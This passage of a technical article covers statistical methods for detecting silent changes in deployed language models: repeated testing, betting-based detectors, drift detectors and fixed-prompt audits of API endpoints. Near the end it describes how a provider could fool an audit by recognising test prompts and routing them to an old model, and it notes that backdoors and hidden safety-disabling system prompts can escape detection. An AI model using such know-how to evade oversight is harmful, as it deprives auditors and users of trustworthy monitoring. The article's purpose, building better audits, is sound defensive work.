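The developer could instead reduce the number of metrics before testing. Whether this helps depends mainly on how correlated the metrics are. If they are uncorrelated and all shift by 0.3 standard deviations, cutting them from 50 to ten lowers the chance of detection from 49% to 19%, because it discards four-fifths of the evidence.

With a common correlation of 0.5, the comparison reverses. Ten metrics count as 3.1 independent ones, close to the 3.8 for all 50, and 26 days are enough to estimate their covariance matrix, with an inflation factor of 1.8. If half of the ten rise by 0.3 and half fall by the same amount, a T² test with the estimated matrix has about a 21% chance of detecting the change, which is low but higher than the 8% for all 50 metrics with φ = 1.

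The developer has to choose the ten metrics without looking at the suspect days. They can, for example, use an older log to group metrics that move together, then keep one from each group. The 40 discarded metrics may include the only one that changed.

A smaller set of metrics also makes it possible to monitor their correlations. Bao, Cheong and colleagues (2026), in *A spectral approach for online covariance change point detection*, multiply the covariance matrix of recent data by the inverse of the baseline covariance matrix and track the eigenvalues of the product as observations arrive. The method needs more baseline observations than metrics, so it cannot be used with 50 metrics and 26 days of baseline data. The recent data can have fewer observations than metrics, because only the baseline matrix must be invertible.

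Averaging over shorter periods also lowers the ratio of metrics to observations, by adding observations. With 50 metrics and a 26-day baseline, six-hour averages give 104 observations and reduce the inflation factor to 2.0, while hourly averages give 624 and reduce it to 1.1. Both factors hold only if the periods are independent, and neighbouring hours are not. Daily data would require baselines of 104 and 624 days to reach the same factors.

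## Controlling false alarms when the test is repeated every day

The developer in the running example tests once, on day 30, because users are complaining. To catch silent changes before users do, the developer would have to test every day, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm. The one application of VC* to real data shows how much these added false alarms matter.

### VC* on patients' smartphones

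Martin and colleagues analysed the records of 41 adolescents and young adults with affective instability, whose phones passively logged their movements and calls. They kept 43 stretches of data, each at least 14 days long and with no more than three missing days in a row. They interpolated the gaps, rank-transformed each metric to a normal distribution and subtracted the weekday pattern. Then they replayed each stretch one day at a time, with the seven-day minimum baseline and the restarts described earlier. The scan looked back up to seven days, and every test used a 5% threshold.

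VC* raised 99 alarms across 31 patients, while each of the other tests raised 31 to 33 alarms across 15 to 17 patients. Nobody knows which alarms were correct, and the clinical data didn't resolve this. Patients with more VC* alarms tended to sleep less efficiently and seek new experiences less, but neither correlation was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Patients with a diagnosed personality disorder had no more alarms than the others.

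Martin and colleagues write that the large number of alarms likely comes from applying a fixed threshold repeatedly, and they call the right significance level an open question. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the other tests used the same threshold just as often. The interpolation may have contributed, along with higher power and persistent habits. The values for a filled-in day lie between those of the neighbouring days, which makes them similar. Shuffling separates these days, so the null distribution doesn't account for the similarity.

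### From 20 days to a year

Independent daily tests with a 5% significance threshold raise a false alarm every 20 days on average, or about 18 a year. In a 30-day record with testing from day 9, the chance of at least one false alarm is 68%. To have one false alarm a year on average, the developer needs a threshold of 1/365, or about 0.3%.

The stricter threshold delays detection. The table gives the chance that a single T² test on the average of the changed days detects the shift in the running example, assuming the baseline and the date of the change are known.

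| Days since the change | Threshold 5% | Threshold 1/365 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49% | 14% |
| 8 | 89% | 57% |
| 12 | 99% | 90% |

Tests on neighbouring days share most of their data, however, so false alarms come in clusters. For example, suppose a two-sided test at the 5% level uses the average of one metric over the last four days, with a known baseline. Neighbouring averages have a correlation of 0.75, so the day after a false alarm has a 38% chance of another. In the long run, 5% of days still give a false alarm, but a new run of alarms begins about every 32 days.

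Dependence between tests could also shorten the average run length, but only to a limited extent. If each test has a false-alarm probability of α, the chance of a false alarm in the first n tests is at most nα, however the tests are related. Adding up the chances of having had no alarm after 0, 1, 2 and more tests gives an average run length of at least (1/α + 1)/2. A threshold of 1/730 therefore guarantees an average of at least a year between the start of monitoring and the first false alarm. Daily use of VC* is therefore defensible if each day's shuffling test has the stated level, which requires unchanged days to be independent.

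Short records allow too few distinct shuffles to reach such low thresholds. A two-day-old change can't pass a threshold of 1/365 until the record has 28 days, and a four-day-old change needs 12 days. Low thresholds also make the p-value harder to estimate. With 5,000 shuffles, only about 14 fall beyond the threshold, and that count varies by about a quarter from one set of shuffles to the next.

### What a restart does to the baseline

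A false alarm takes time to investigate and also interrupts testing, because VC* then discards the old baseline. It keeps between two and eight days of data, depending on when it dates the change, and resumes testing once it has nine. If it dates the change to the previous day, the developer has no test for the next six days.

The developer with 50 metrics needs 59 days of data before every baseline in the scan is long enough for an unshrunk covariance matrix. If the tests are independent, the chance of getting that far without a false alarm is 8% with a false-alarm rate of 5% per test, and 87% with a rate of 1/365. A loose threshold therefore tends to keep the baselines so short that VC* has to ignore correlations.

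The days kept after a false alarm are also a biased sample, because VC* selected the date because the days after it looked unusual. These days begin the new baseline, so when the metrics return to their normal level, the return looks like a change. The shuffling test doesn't correct for this, since it treats the retained days as an unselected sample.

### Betting against "no change"

Martin and colleagues designed a powerful test first and left repeated use for later. Researchers working on anytime-valid inference instead start from a guarantee that holds whenever the analyst looks at the data or decides to stop, then look for power within that constraint. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) surveys this work, in which researchers measure evidence against a hypothesis by the money a gambler would win betting against it.

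For change detection, the gambler doesn't know when a change will come, so they stake a new dollar every day. Each bet multiplies its stake by $1+\lambda_t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the day's return and $\lambda_t$ is the fraction of the money at risk. The gambler chooses $\lambda_t$, and the rule for computing $r_t$, before seeing the day's data. The total value of all the bets is then

$$M_t=(1+M_{t-1})(1+\lambda_t r_t),\qquad M_0=0,$$

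and the monitor raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches 1/α.

The guarantee follows in two steps. If nothing has changed and the expected return is never positive, the total grows by at most the one new dollar a day on average. At the time τ of the alarm, the expected total is therefore at most the expected number of days:

$$E[M_\tau]\le E[\tau].$$

But the total at that time is at least 1/α, so the average run length E[τ] is at least 1/α too. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, define an e-detector as any non-negative statistic that satisfies the inequality for every stopping rule. Their CUSUM version keeps only the most successful bet instead of adding them up.

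Suppose a score averages 0.3 on normal days and 0.7 after a change, and the return is the score minus 0.3. If scores always equalled their averages, $M_t$ would rise by one a day before the change, reaching 26 after 26 days. With λ = 0.5, each day after the change multiplies the money by 1.2, and $M_t$ passes 365 on the fourteenth such day. Doubling the guaranteed run length to two years delays the alarm by only four days, because the winnings compound.

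An average run length can hide many early false alarms, as Quesenberry's control charts showed. Saha and Ramdas (2026) also state in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* that, for a sum of bets like this one, the chance of a false alarm within n observations is at most nα. With a threshold of 365, this bound is 8% for the first 30 days. A daily test at level α has the same bound, but the e-detector guarantees twice the average run length.

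Shin and colleagues illustrate the method with the point differences of a basketball team, the Cleveland Cavaliers. They defined poor form as losing by at least one point on average and set the threshold at 1,000 games. The detector signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team. They didn't need to estimate a baseline because they defined in advance what counted as normal. A developer could do the same for a metric with a natural limit, for instance by declaring that the average refusal rate should not exceed 5%. The days don't have to be independent, but each day's expected rate, given everything that came before, has to stay within the limit. A run of days with unusually many sensitive questions could push the expected rate above it.

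### A calibration sample of 30

Most silent changes don't come with a limit that the developer could state beforehand. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, replace the stated limit with a calibration sample of $m_c$ observations from before monitoring begins, $Z_1,\dots,Z_{m_c}$. At each step, their method chooses a scoring function $f_t$ that should be high after a change and low before it. The return is the new observation's score minus the average score of the calibration sample:

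$$r_t=f_t(X_t)-\frac1{m_c}\sum_{i=1}^{m_c}f_t(Z_i).$$

The scoring function can change as evidence accumulates. One version represents each text or image by an embedding, a list of numbers computed by a neural network. It estimates the most likely change point in the data seen so far, then trains a classifier to separate observations before that point from those after it. Another version has a language model propose yes-or-no questions whose answers seem to have shifted, and trains the classifier on the answers. An ensemble averages the two detectors, which preserves the guarantee on false alarms.

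Zhou and colleagues prove that the average run length is at least 1/α in the limit of a large calibration sample, under these conditions:

- The observations are independent, and the calibration sample comes from the pre-change distribution and is independent of the monitored data.
- The scoring function depends only on earlier monitored observations, never on the calibration sample.
- Scores lie between −B and B, and λ is at most 1/(2B).
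- The scoring functions come from a class simple enough that calibration averages converge to their true values for all of them at once.
- The alarm times are uniformly integrable, which roughly means that extremely late alarms don't dominate their average.

The theorem gives no minimum for the calibration sample size $m_c$, so Zhou and colleagues simulated 2,000 unchanged streams for each of several sizes from 10 to 1,000. The average run length exceeded its target in every setting except a sample of 10 with a target of 10,000. With a sample of 30 and a target of 300, the alarm times had much the same distribution as those of a detector given the true mean. They used a sample of 30 in all their experiments.

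In the first experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The question-based version detected this soonest, apart from a monitor given the direction of the change, which was only slightly faster. Its questions converged on ambiance. In the bird photographs, the share with yellow bills or the share with white crowns increased, and the ensemble was fastest, followed by the question-based version. A monitor with a fixed score based on a written description of the right change was often slower than the adaptive ones, so a correct description of the change doesn't guarantee a good score for detecting it.

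The third experiment involved a real model update. Doctors in the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco, use an AI scribe to draft their clinical notes. The vendor updated its model on 25 February 2026 and disclosed little except the date. Zhou and colleagues monitored the doctors' edits to drafts from the 60 days on either side of the update. All the adaptive monitors detected the change much faster than the fixed ones, and the ensemble and the embedding version were the fastest. The learned questions showed that doctors deleted unnecessary material less often after the update, which matched what the rheumatologists reported.

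This experiment is closer to the developer's problem than the smartphone study, because the update changed a deployed generative model on a known date. But each observation was a single note, and each simulated stream drew its notes from pools covering the 60 days before and the 60 days after the update. This sampling removes most of the dependence between notes from the same day. The checks on unchanged streams used the reviews and the photographs, not the clinical notes, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms in a live log.

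### Error that never averages out

Thirty observations seem too few, given that control charts may need hundreds or thousands. Every return subtracts an average from the same calibration sample, so with a fixed scoring function every return contains the same error. If the scores have variance σ², the sum of n returns on unchanged data has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(n+\frac{n^2}{m_c}\right).$$

The first term is the noise in the new observations, and the second comes from the calibration average. They are equal when n = $m_c$. With a calibration sample of 30, the second term is ten times the first after 300 observations.

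The simulations nevertheless show adequate average run lengths, and the reason is the one that made Quesenberry's averages misleading. Zhou and colleagues' fixed scores had a standard deviation of 0.22, so a calibration average over 30 of them has a standard error of 0.04. For λ = 0.5 and a threshold of 300, treating $M_t$ as a continuous random process gives these approximate run lengths:

| Calibration average | Average run length |
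|---|---|
| One standard error too low | 110 |
| Exact | 300 |
| One standard error too high | 10,000 |

The very long runs raise the overall average above the target, despite the short ones. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that the detector was extremely conservative with fixed scores. But the developer has only one calibration sample, and about half of all samples give a run length below the target. With learned scores, the average was much closer to the target. A likely reason is that the error changes whenever the classifier does, so the errors partly cancel out.

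Thirty observations are therefore enough on average over many users, but may not be enough for a particular user. Jiang and Yang recommend stating a minimum run length together with the share of reference samples that may fall short of it. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* also criticises thresholds that are right only on average, and uses resampling to find ones that protect the individual user. For one specialised chart, *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* recommends at least 100 reference subgroups if the run length must be guaranteed.

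For logs, how the developer collects the calibration sample matters as much as its size. Thirty chats from one afternoon share whatever was particular to that day, so together they may contain little more information than a single observation. Collecting a fresh calibration sample for each new observation would remove the problem, because the errors would then be independent and average zero, but only someone who can still run the old model can do this.

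### Fixed and expanding baselines

A threshold can also allow for the calibration error directly. *Sequential Monitoring for Distributional Changepoints Using Degenerate U-Statistics* (Boniece, Horváth and Trapani, 2025) compares a history of m observations with the k observations since, using distances between pairs of observations much as sample divergence does. Its threshold contains the factor (1 + k/m)², so it rises as monitoring continues. The threshold is meant to give a 5% chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period. In simulations with a history of only 50 observations of five independent metrics, followed by 500 more, the chance was between 4.0% and 6.6%.

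The drawback is low power to detect late changes, because the threshold has risen by then. An expanding baseline reduces this loss of power by adding older monitored observations to the history, but if they contain an undetected change, that change becomes part of the baseline. Boniece and colleagues compared the two approaches using a history of 200 observations and a monitoring period of 1,000. Both detectors in the table search over recent windows, and the delays are medians among detected changes.

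| Change | Fixed baseline | Expanding baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Means rise by 0.25σ after 500 observations | 79%, delay 319 | 96%, delay 115 |
| Mild mixed change after 500 observations | 34%, delay 347 | 91%, delay 159 |
| Means rise by only 0.15σ | 85%, delay 432 | 49%, delay 168 |

The expanding baseline was much better for late changes but missed half of the very weak ones. The test has limited time to detect a change before the baseline starts to absorb post-change data, and a weak change takes longer than that to detect.

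VC* also has an expanding baseline, and it has much less time to detect a change. With a seven-day scan, day 27, when the developer made the change, remains a candidate change date until day 34. From day 35, every baseline includes post-change data. The change is then eight days old, and at a threshold of 1/365 even the T² test with a known baseline and change date detects it only 57% of the time. A stricter threshold should therefore be combined with either a longer scan or a fixed baseline for slow comparisons alongside VC* for fast ones.

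Boniece and colleagues also applied their detectors to hourly sensor data from a metro train's compressor. With 85 hours of history, all three versions raised an alarm between 06:00 and 07:00 on the day of a recorded air leak that began at 14:30. None raised an alarm in two other weeks without a recorded failure. Two weeks are weak evidence about false alarms, but the smartphone study had no recorded events to compare with its alarms.

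*TWIN* (Bastian and Kutta, 2025) avoids part of the trade-off by comparing the first ℓ observations with the last ℓ, for every ℓ up to half the record. The early window can grow beyond the original training sample, which reduces its error, but it never includes the most recent half of the data. For a shift of a given size, the detection delay grows only logarithmically with the time before the change, while with many methods that use a fixed training sample it can grow in proportion to that time.

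A self-starting CUSUM compares each observation with all the earlier ones. According to *CUSUM Average Run Length* (2019), it has exactly the same average run length on unchanged data as a chart with a known baseline, without needing a large reference sample. But after a change, the shifted readings enter the baseline immediately. If a metric shifts after 26 days and the chart raises no alarm, the running mean will be halfway to the new level after another 26 days. The run length also depends partly on the first few readings, so the same chart can perform differently for two users.

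Saha and Ramdas keep an exact guarantee without a calibration sample. They run an e-detector for every distribution that could describe unchanged data, and raise an alarm only when the smallest of these statistics reaches the threshold. The true pre-change distribution is one of the candidates, so the smallest statistic can't exceed the one for the true distribution, and the false-alarm guarantee for that statistic also holds for the smallest. After a change, no single distribution fits both the old and the new data, so even the smallest statistic grows.

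For a shift of β in one metric with standard deviation σ, the delay is roughly

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{\beta^2}\,\log\frac1\alpha,$$

provided that the unchanged history is much longer than the delay itself. With a guaranteed run length of a year, this is 12 days for a shift of one standard deviation and 131 days for a shift of 0.3. The developer's change would therefore need a detector that combines the 50 metrics, while the worked examples in the article cover single measurements and simple two-state processes.

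### Drift detectors in everyday use

Many companies run drift detectors, which compare each day's data with a fixed reference set. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured their false alarms on census data with 14 metrics. The data for each of 30 simulated days was a random batch from the reference set, so every alarm was false.

The population stability index, which is popular in credit scoring, did worst. It sorts a metric's values into bins and sums $(a-b)\ln(a/b)$ over the bins, where a and b are the fractions of the batch and the reference that fall in each bin. With the usual alarm threshold of 0.2, it raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50, on 29 days with batches of 100, on 12.2 days with batches of 150 and on 1.6 days with batches of 200.

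Sampling noise explains the result for the smallest batches. With ten equally full bins and n observations, the index averages about 9/n on unchanged data, or 0.18 for a batch of 50. Each metric then has about a 35% chance of exceeding 0.2, and at least one of the 14 almost certainly will. The same calculation predicts far fewer alarms than Singh found for batches of 100 and 150. Nearly empty bins, where the logarithm becomes very large, may explain the extra alarms.

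The other detectors included the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distributions of single metrics, and two that compare all the metrics together. These three mostly raised an alarm on fewer than one day in 30. Singh concludes that a Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms substantially, but the reported counts are identical with and without it. The counts average 0.2 to 0.3 days in 30. A 5% false-alarm rate would give 1.5 days, and the corrected level that Singh used, 0.7%, would give 0.2. Both sets of runs therefore probably used the corrected level, and the study doesn't show how these tests behave without the correction.

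A detector can also have few false alarms because it hardly responds to anything. When Singh added up to 20 years to people's ages and used batches of 200, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on 90% of the days with drift, while maximum mean discrepancy, one of the two joint detectors, raised none.

Real logs are harder to test than random batches because whole days differ from one another. In the earlier refusal-rate example, this day-to-day variation far exceeds the sampling noise. A test at the 5% level that treats the chats as independent would raise an alarm on 68% of unchanged days, and on 89% with ten times the traffic. Rolling z-tests on another model's scores for each reply have the same weakness if they use the number of replies as the sample size instead of the number of days.

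## Querying the model with fixed prompts instead of watching its logs

Much of the day-to-day variation in a log comes from users, who ask different things on different days. An auditor can remove this variation by always sending the model the same prompts. If the distribution of answers then changes, the cause is on the provider's side, in the model, its hidden instructions, or the software and hardware that run it.

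Fixed prompts also ease the shortage of observations, because the auditor can get more by paying for more queries. The cheapest method, Chauvin and colleagues' log probability tracking, sends a single letter and asks for a single token (a word or part of a word) in reply. At the price they assume, 1,000 such queries cost less than two cents. With 50 metrics, the inverse of the estimated covariance matrix doesn't exist for the developer's 26 daily averages, but with 1,000 independent responses it is only 5% too large on average.

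### Log probabilities from a single token

To produce a token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then draws one at random. The drawn token reveals little about these probabilities, but some providers also return the logarithms of the 5 to 20 largest. These log probabilities fluctuate even when the prompt is fixed, because servers process requests in batches and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different chips. An auditor therefore has to compare distributions of log probabilities instead of checking whether individual values are equal.

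The test has five steps:

1. Send the prompt "x" N times before and N times after the suspected change, and record the log probabilities for the first output token.
2. List every token that appears in any response. If a response lacks one of them, fill in the smallest log probability in that response, since the missing value can't be larger.
3. Average each token's log probability over the N earlier responses and over the N later ones.
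4. Take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages, where $n$ is the number of tokens on the list:

$$S=\frac1{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{\text{before}}-\bar a_i^{\text{after}}\right|.$$

5. Shuffle the 2N responses between the two groups many times to get a p-value, as VC* does with days.

With N = 10, there are 184,756 ways to divide the 20 responses into two groups of 10. Swapping the groups doesn't change S, so the smallest possible p-value is about 1 in 92,000, which is low enough for any threshold a daily monitor might need.

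To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark of 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). They made each version by fine-tuning the model (training it further) for between one and 512 steps, deleting some of its weights, or adding random noise to them. The score is the AUC, the probability that comparing the original with an altered version gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself. Guessing would score 0.5. The costs are for sampling once an hour.

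| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The first two methods clearly differ in cost, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the difference in overall accuracy is uncertain. Tracking was clearly better at detecting small changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 with one weight in 1,024 missing, compared with about one in 16 for the algebra questions and half for the longer answers. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only small add-on matrices. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

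Every alteration in TinyChange affects the weights. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how well the methods detect an edited system prompt like Grok's.

### Four months on live endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect stability because the weights are public. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no change in a combined 6.9 years of observation, which is compatible with one change per endpoint every two or three years.

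Nobody has confirmed these 37 changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. At least one of the 37 was probably trivial. On an endpoint run by the provider Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a cosmetic change in how the software turns tokens into text.

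In this study, Chauvin and colleagues computed S each hour between two adjacent windows of 24 responses. Instead of using the p-value, they reported a change when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean over 100 values. An S of 1.0 means the average token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7. The rule is meant to avoid false alarms on noisy endpoints, but it loses most of the sensitivity the method showed on TinyChange, so the true number of changes may be much higher than 37.

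A change can contaminate the running mean, which is itself a baseline. After a sudden change, S climbs for 24 hours as new responses fill the later window. If the running mean and standard deviation include these values, S can exceed the mean by 12 standard deviations only in the first three hours. For S to pass 1.0 that soon, the log probabilities would have to shift by more than 8 on average, a 3,000-fold change in probability. The running mean and standard deviation should therefore include only values of S that are at least a day old.

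Comparing adjacent windows also works poorly when a rollout is gradual. If a provider moves its traffic to a new version evenly over ten days, the two windows never differ by more than a tenth of the full shift. Chauvin and colleagues suggest CUSUM charts instead, and a CUSUM with a fixed baseline would accumulate the deviations from that baseline as the rollout proceeds.

The main obstacle is access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. Providers can also make tracking more expensive by setting a minimum output length. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service.

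### Prompts with two tied answers

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues developed a method, B3IT, that needs only the output token. It relies on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. The model gives each token a score, divides the scores by the temperature τ and converts the results to probabilities. If the two leading tokens differ in score by g, and all others are far behind, the leader's probability is

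$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g/\tau}}.$$

A border input is a prompt for which the two leading tokens tie, so that each appears half the time. Suppose a small change to the model moves g, the gap between the two tokens' logits, from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the leading token's probability rises from 50% to 50.2%, which would take tens of thousands of queries to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 the other token almost never appears.

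If d is the change in g, each query contributes a squared signal-to-noise ratio of

$$\frac{d^2\,p(1-p)}{\tau^2}.$$

As the temperature τ approaches zero, p(1 − p) stays at ¼ for a tied prompt, so the ratio grows without limit. For any other prompt, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, faster than τ², so the ratio falls to zero. Lowering the temperature therefore makes tied prompts (border inputs) more sensitive and all other prompts useless.

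Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and fluctuations in the servers' arithmetic produce them. To find them, an auditor sends random short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. With 1,000 prompts per endpoint, this search found at least one border input on 73% of 131 endpoints, and with 2,000 it found one on 76%. The method fails on some reasoning models if the provider hides the long chain of thought they write before answering.

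The simplest test raises an alarm when an answer appears or disappears. If two answers are tied, three new samples will all agree by chance 25% of the time, so a test on five border inputs would raise a false alarm 76% of the time. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues instead averaged the difference in answer frequencies over the five prompts. On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, this gave an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The next best method that uses only output tokens scored 0.61 at that price and needed $67 to reach 0.88.

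They also monitored 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. This is nearly three times the rate in the log probability study, although the endpoints and alarm rules differed. One of the eight matches a changelog entry from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

A border input usually works for only one model, so the auditor may have to search for new ones after each change. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* by using the same prompts for every endpoint. Their Stability Monitor makes 800 short requests, represents the first token of each answer as a vector and compares the vectors with those from a baseline run. The test statistic is related to sample divergence, and betting methods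 combine the p-values from successive runs. The baseline contains no later data until there is an alarm, as in VC*. After an alarm, the latest run becomes the new baseline.

In validation, Leshin and colleagues changed a model's family, version, serving software or numerical precision, and the next run detected each change. A reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 runs to detect, and there were no false alarms. In live monitoring in November 2025, nearly every run on one provider's endpoint signalled a change, so its behaviour was unstable rather than changed. An alarm in December had a clearer cause. The provider, Parasail, confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

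All the p-values share the error of a single baseline run, so multiplying the evidence from successive runs would count that error repeatedly. Averaging the evidence would preserve the false-alarm guarantee for any fixed number of runs but would reduce statistical power.

### Whole answers and named behaviours

A first token gives little information about how the model now behaves. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares longer answers, using the 50-token method in the table above. It tests a service against a reference, which can be a published model or the same service at an earlier time. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token. It signals a difference if answers from the two sources resemble each other less than answers from the same source do.

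With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against watermarking and quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits to save money). When Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, 11 differed from the weights that Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1. However, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test's power against quantization of smaller models stayed below 20%. It also reports large differences between copies of the same model running on different serving software.

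In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use ordinary user questions, which a provider can't easily recognise as a test. They send each question once to the provider and 100 times to their own copy of the model. Then they score every answer by how predictable its tokens are under that copy and record where the provider's answer ranks. If the models are the same, the ranks are spread evenly. The test was good at detecting hidden system prompts that disable safety rules, but neither it nor Gao and colleagues' test could reliably detect 8-bit quantization. Zhu, Ye and colleagues' test also requires a local copy of the model, so it can't be used on closed models.

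A statistically significant difference can be trivial. Gao and colleagues' test signalled a difference every time on one provider's Mistral endpoint because each answer was missing a space at the start. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test signalled a difference 21% of the time.

Metrics like those the developer logs are easier to interpret. Dima and colleagues had models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets from fixed prompts, then compared word counts, sentiment and similar scores one at a time. A shift in one of these scores shows directly what changed, but the method needs a lot of text. With 22,000 texts per sample, one score could distinguish a mixture in which a newer model wrote 1% of the texts from one in which it wrote 5%, but not 0% from 1%.

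Detecting the replacement of a whole model is much cheaper. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick from a short list, such as numbers or colours, because models differ in how often they pick each option. They store 5,000 reference answers to five such prompts, then collect 250 new answers per audit, which costs between $0.003 and $0.048. They examined four models at several sample sizes, and with 250 new answers, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. The reference is 20 times as large as the new sample, so it contributes less than 5% of the variance in a comparison. The test can also report a difference when only the settings have changed, which is a nuisance when looking for substituted models but useful for detecting silent changes.

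The same approach works for agents. *AgentProv* (2026) gives a model fixed situations where it has to choose a tool, and compares how often it chooses each one.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, start from a behaviour the auditor cares about. They give each prompt to the old model and the new one, and a scoring program rates both answers, for instance for toxicity. With scores b and b′, the money in a running bet against "no important change" becomes

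$$W_t=W_{t-1}\,\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

Here φ is a small neural network trained on earlier prompts to tell the two models' scores apart, and ε is the largest difference the auditor will tolerate. If the true difference is at most ε, the average of the fraction is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1, so the bet has no expected profit.

The test detected increased toxicity almost 80% of the time even in the fine-tuned models closest to the original, using up to 2,000 prompts. When comparing two models' translations, it almost always needed no more than 100 samples to find a difference larger than the tolerance. Richter and colleagues set that tolerance to the difference made by adding examples to the prompt, which is a practical way to define a change that matters.

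The test requires the old model, which is usually gone after a silent change. The auditor could instead store the old model's answers to several thousand prompts in advance. Each stored answer should serve in only one bet, because reusing it would repeat the same random error. A monitor that ran every day would run out of stored answers, so this test is better suited to following up an alarm from a less demanding one.

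### What fixed prompts miss

Log probability tracking responds to a new chip as readily as to a new model. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose both kinds of change, since either can affect reproducibility. But a developer who receives an alarm still has to find out whether anything important changed. More data makes this harder, because a test of exact equality will eventually detect differences too small to affect anyone. Of the methods above, only Richter and colleagues' test has a built-in tolerance for small differences.

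Other changes, such as a fault that affects only long conversations, image inputs or tool calls, don't alter the response to "x" at all. The Grok incidents involved system prompts that xAI used on X, so an auditor who queried the company's developer service would probably have seen no change. Richter and colleagues warn that their test can miss backdoors, which alter the model's behaviour only when a particular trigger appears.

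A fault that affects random requests is also hard to catch with a few queries. If it affects 1% of them, an hourly query hits it about once every four days. A log of a million chats contains around 10,000 affected replies, and a search for garbled text could find them even if the daily averages barely change.

A provider that wants to hide a change could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the old model. This is easiest if the prompt is always the letter "x". Chauvin and colleagues reply that the deception would risk inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage the provider's reputation more than the undisclosed update. The ordinary questions that Zhu and colleagues use offer better protection.

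### A pre-change baseline for log probabilities

Log probabilities would suit a test like VC*, because each response provides a vector of continuous measurements and the auditor can collect hundreds of these vectors before any change. No published study appears to have tried this. The figures in the proposal below are calculations, not experimental results.

Each observation would be one hourly response instead of a daily average, so two weeks of queries would give a baseline of 336 responses. Suppose the provider returns 20 log probabilities, for the same 20 tokens in every baseline response. The auditor subtracts the log probability of the most likely token from each of the other 19. Because all probabilities must sum to 1, a rise in one token's score lowers the log probabilities of all the others, and the subtraction cancels this shared effect.

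The auditor then divides each of the 19 values by its baseline standard deviation. S has no such step, so the noisiest tokens can dominate it. If one token's log probability has a standard deviation of 0.02 and another's has 0.5, a shift of 0.1 in the first is five times its standard deviation but still smaller than the typical random difference between two 24-hour averages of the second.

For each candidate hour in the last two days, the auditor computes $Q_k$ with a baseline from all earlier responses. With 336 responses and 19 values, the estimated inverse covariance matrix is only 6% too large on average. VC* could therefore keep the correlations, which it has to discard when metrics outnumber observations. Each candidate would get its own p-value, and the auditor would correct the smallest for the number of candidates. For daily testing, the threshold would again be 1/730.

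The longer baseline also reduces noise. The difference between the average of 24 new responses and the average of the preceding 24 has a variance proportional to 1/24 + 1/24. With 336 baseline responses, the second term falls to 1/336, which cuts the variance by almost half. Suppose all 19 values are uncorrelated and shift by 0.23 standard deviations. With a known change time and covariance matrix, a T² test on the average of the new responses would have about a 41% chance of detecting the shift after one day and 91% after two. VC* would be somewhat less likely to detect it.

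After an alarm, the auditor should start a new baseline but keep the old one. If the provider rolls the change back, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the auditor can compare new responses with the old baseline to check whether the model is behaving as it did before the change.

These figures assume that hourly responses are independent, but they may not be, because server load follows daily and weekly cycles and a provider may use different hardware on different days. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that monitors should often look for changes in the distribution of each observation given the earlier ones. If responses from the same day share 10% of their variance, 24 queries in a day give about as much information as seven independent ones, and no number of queries that day gives more information than ten independent ones.

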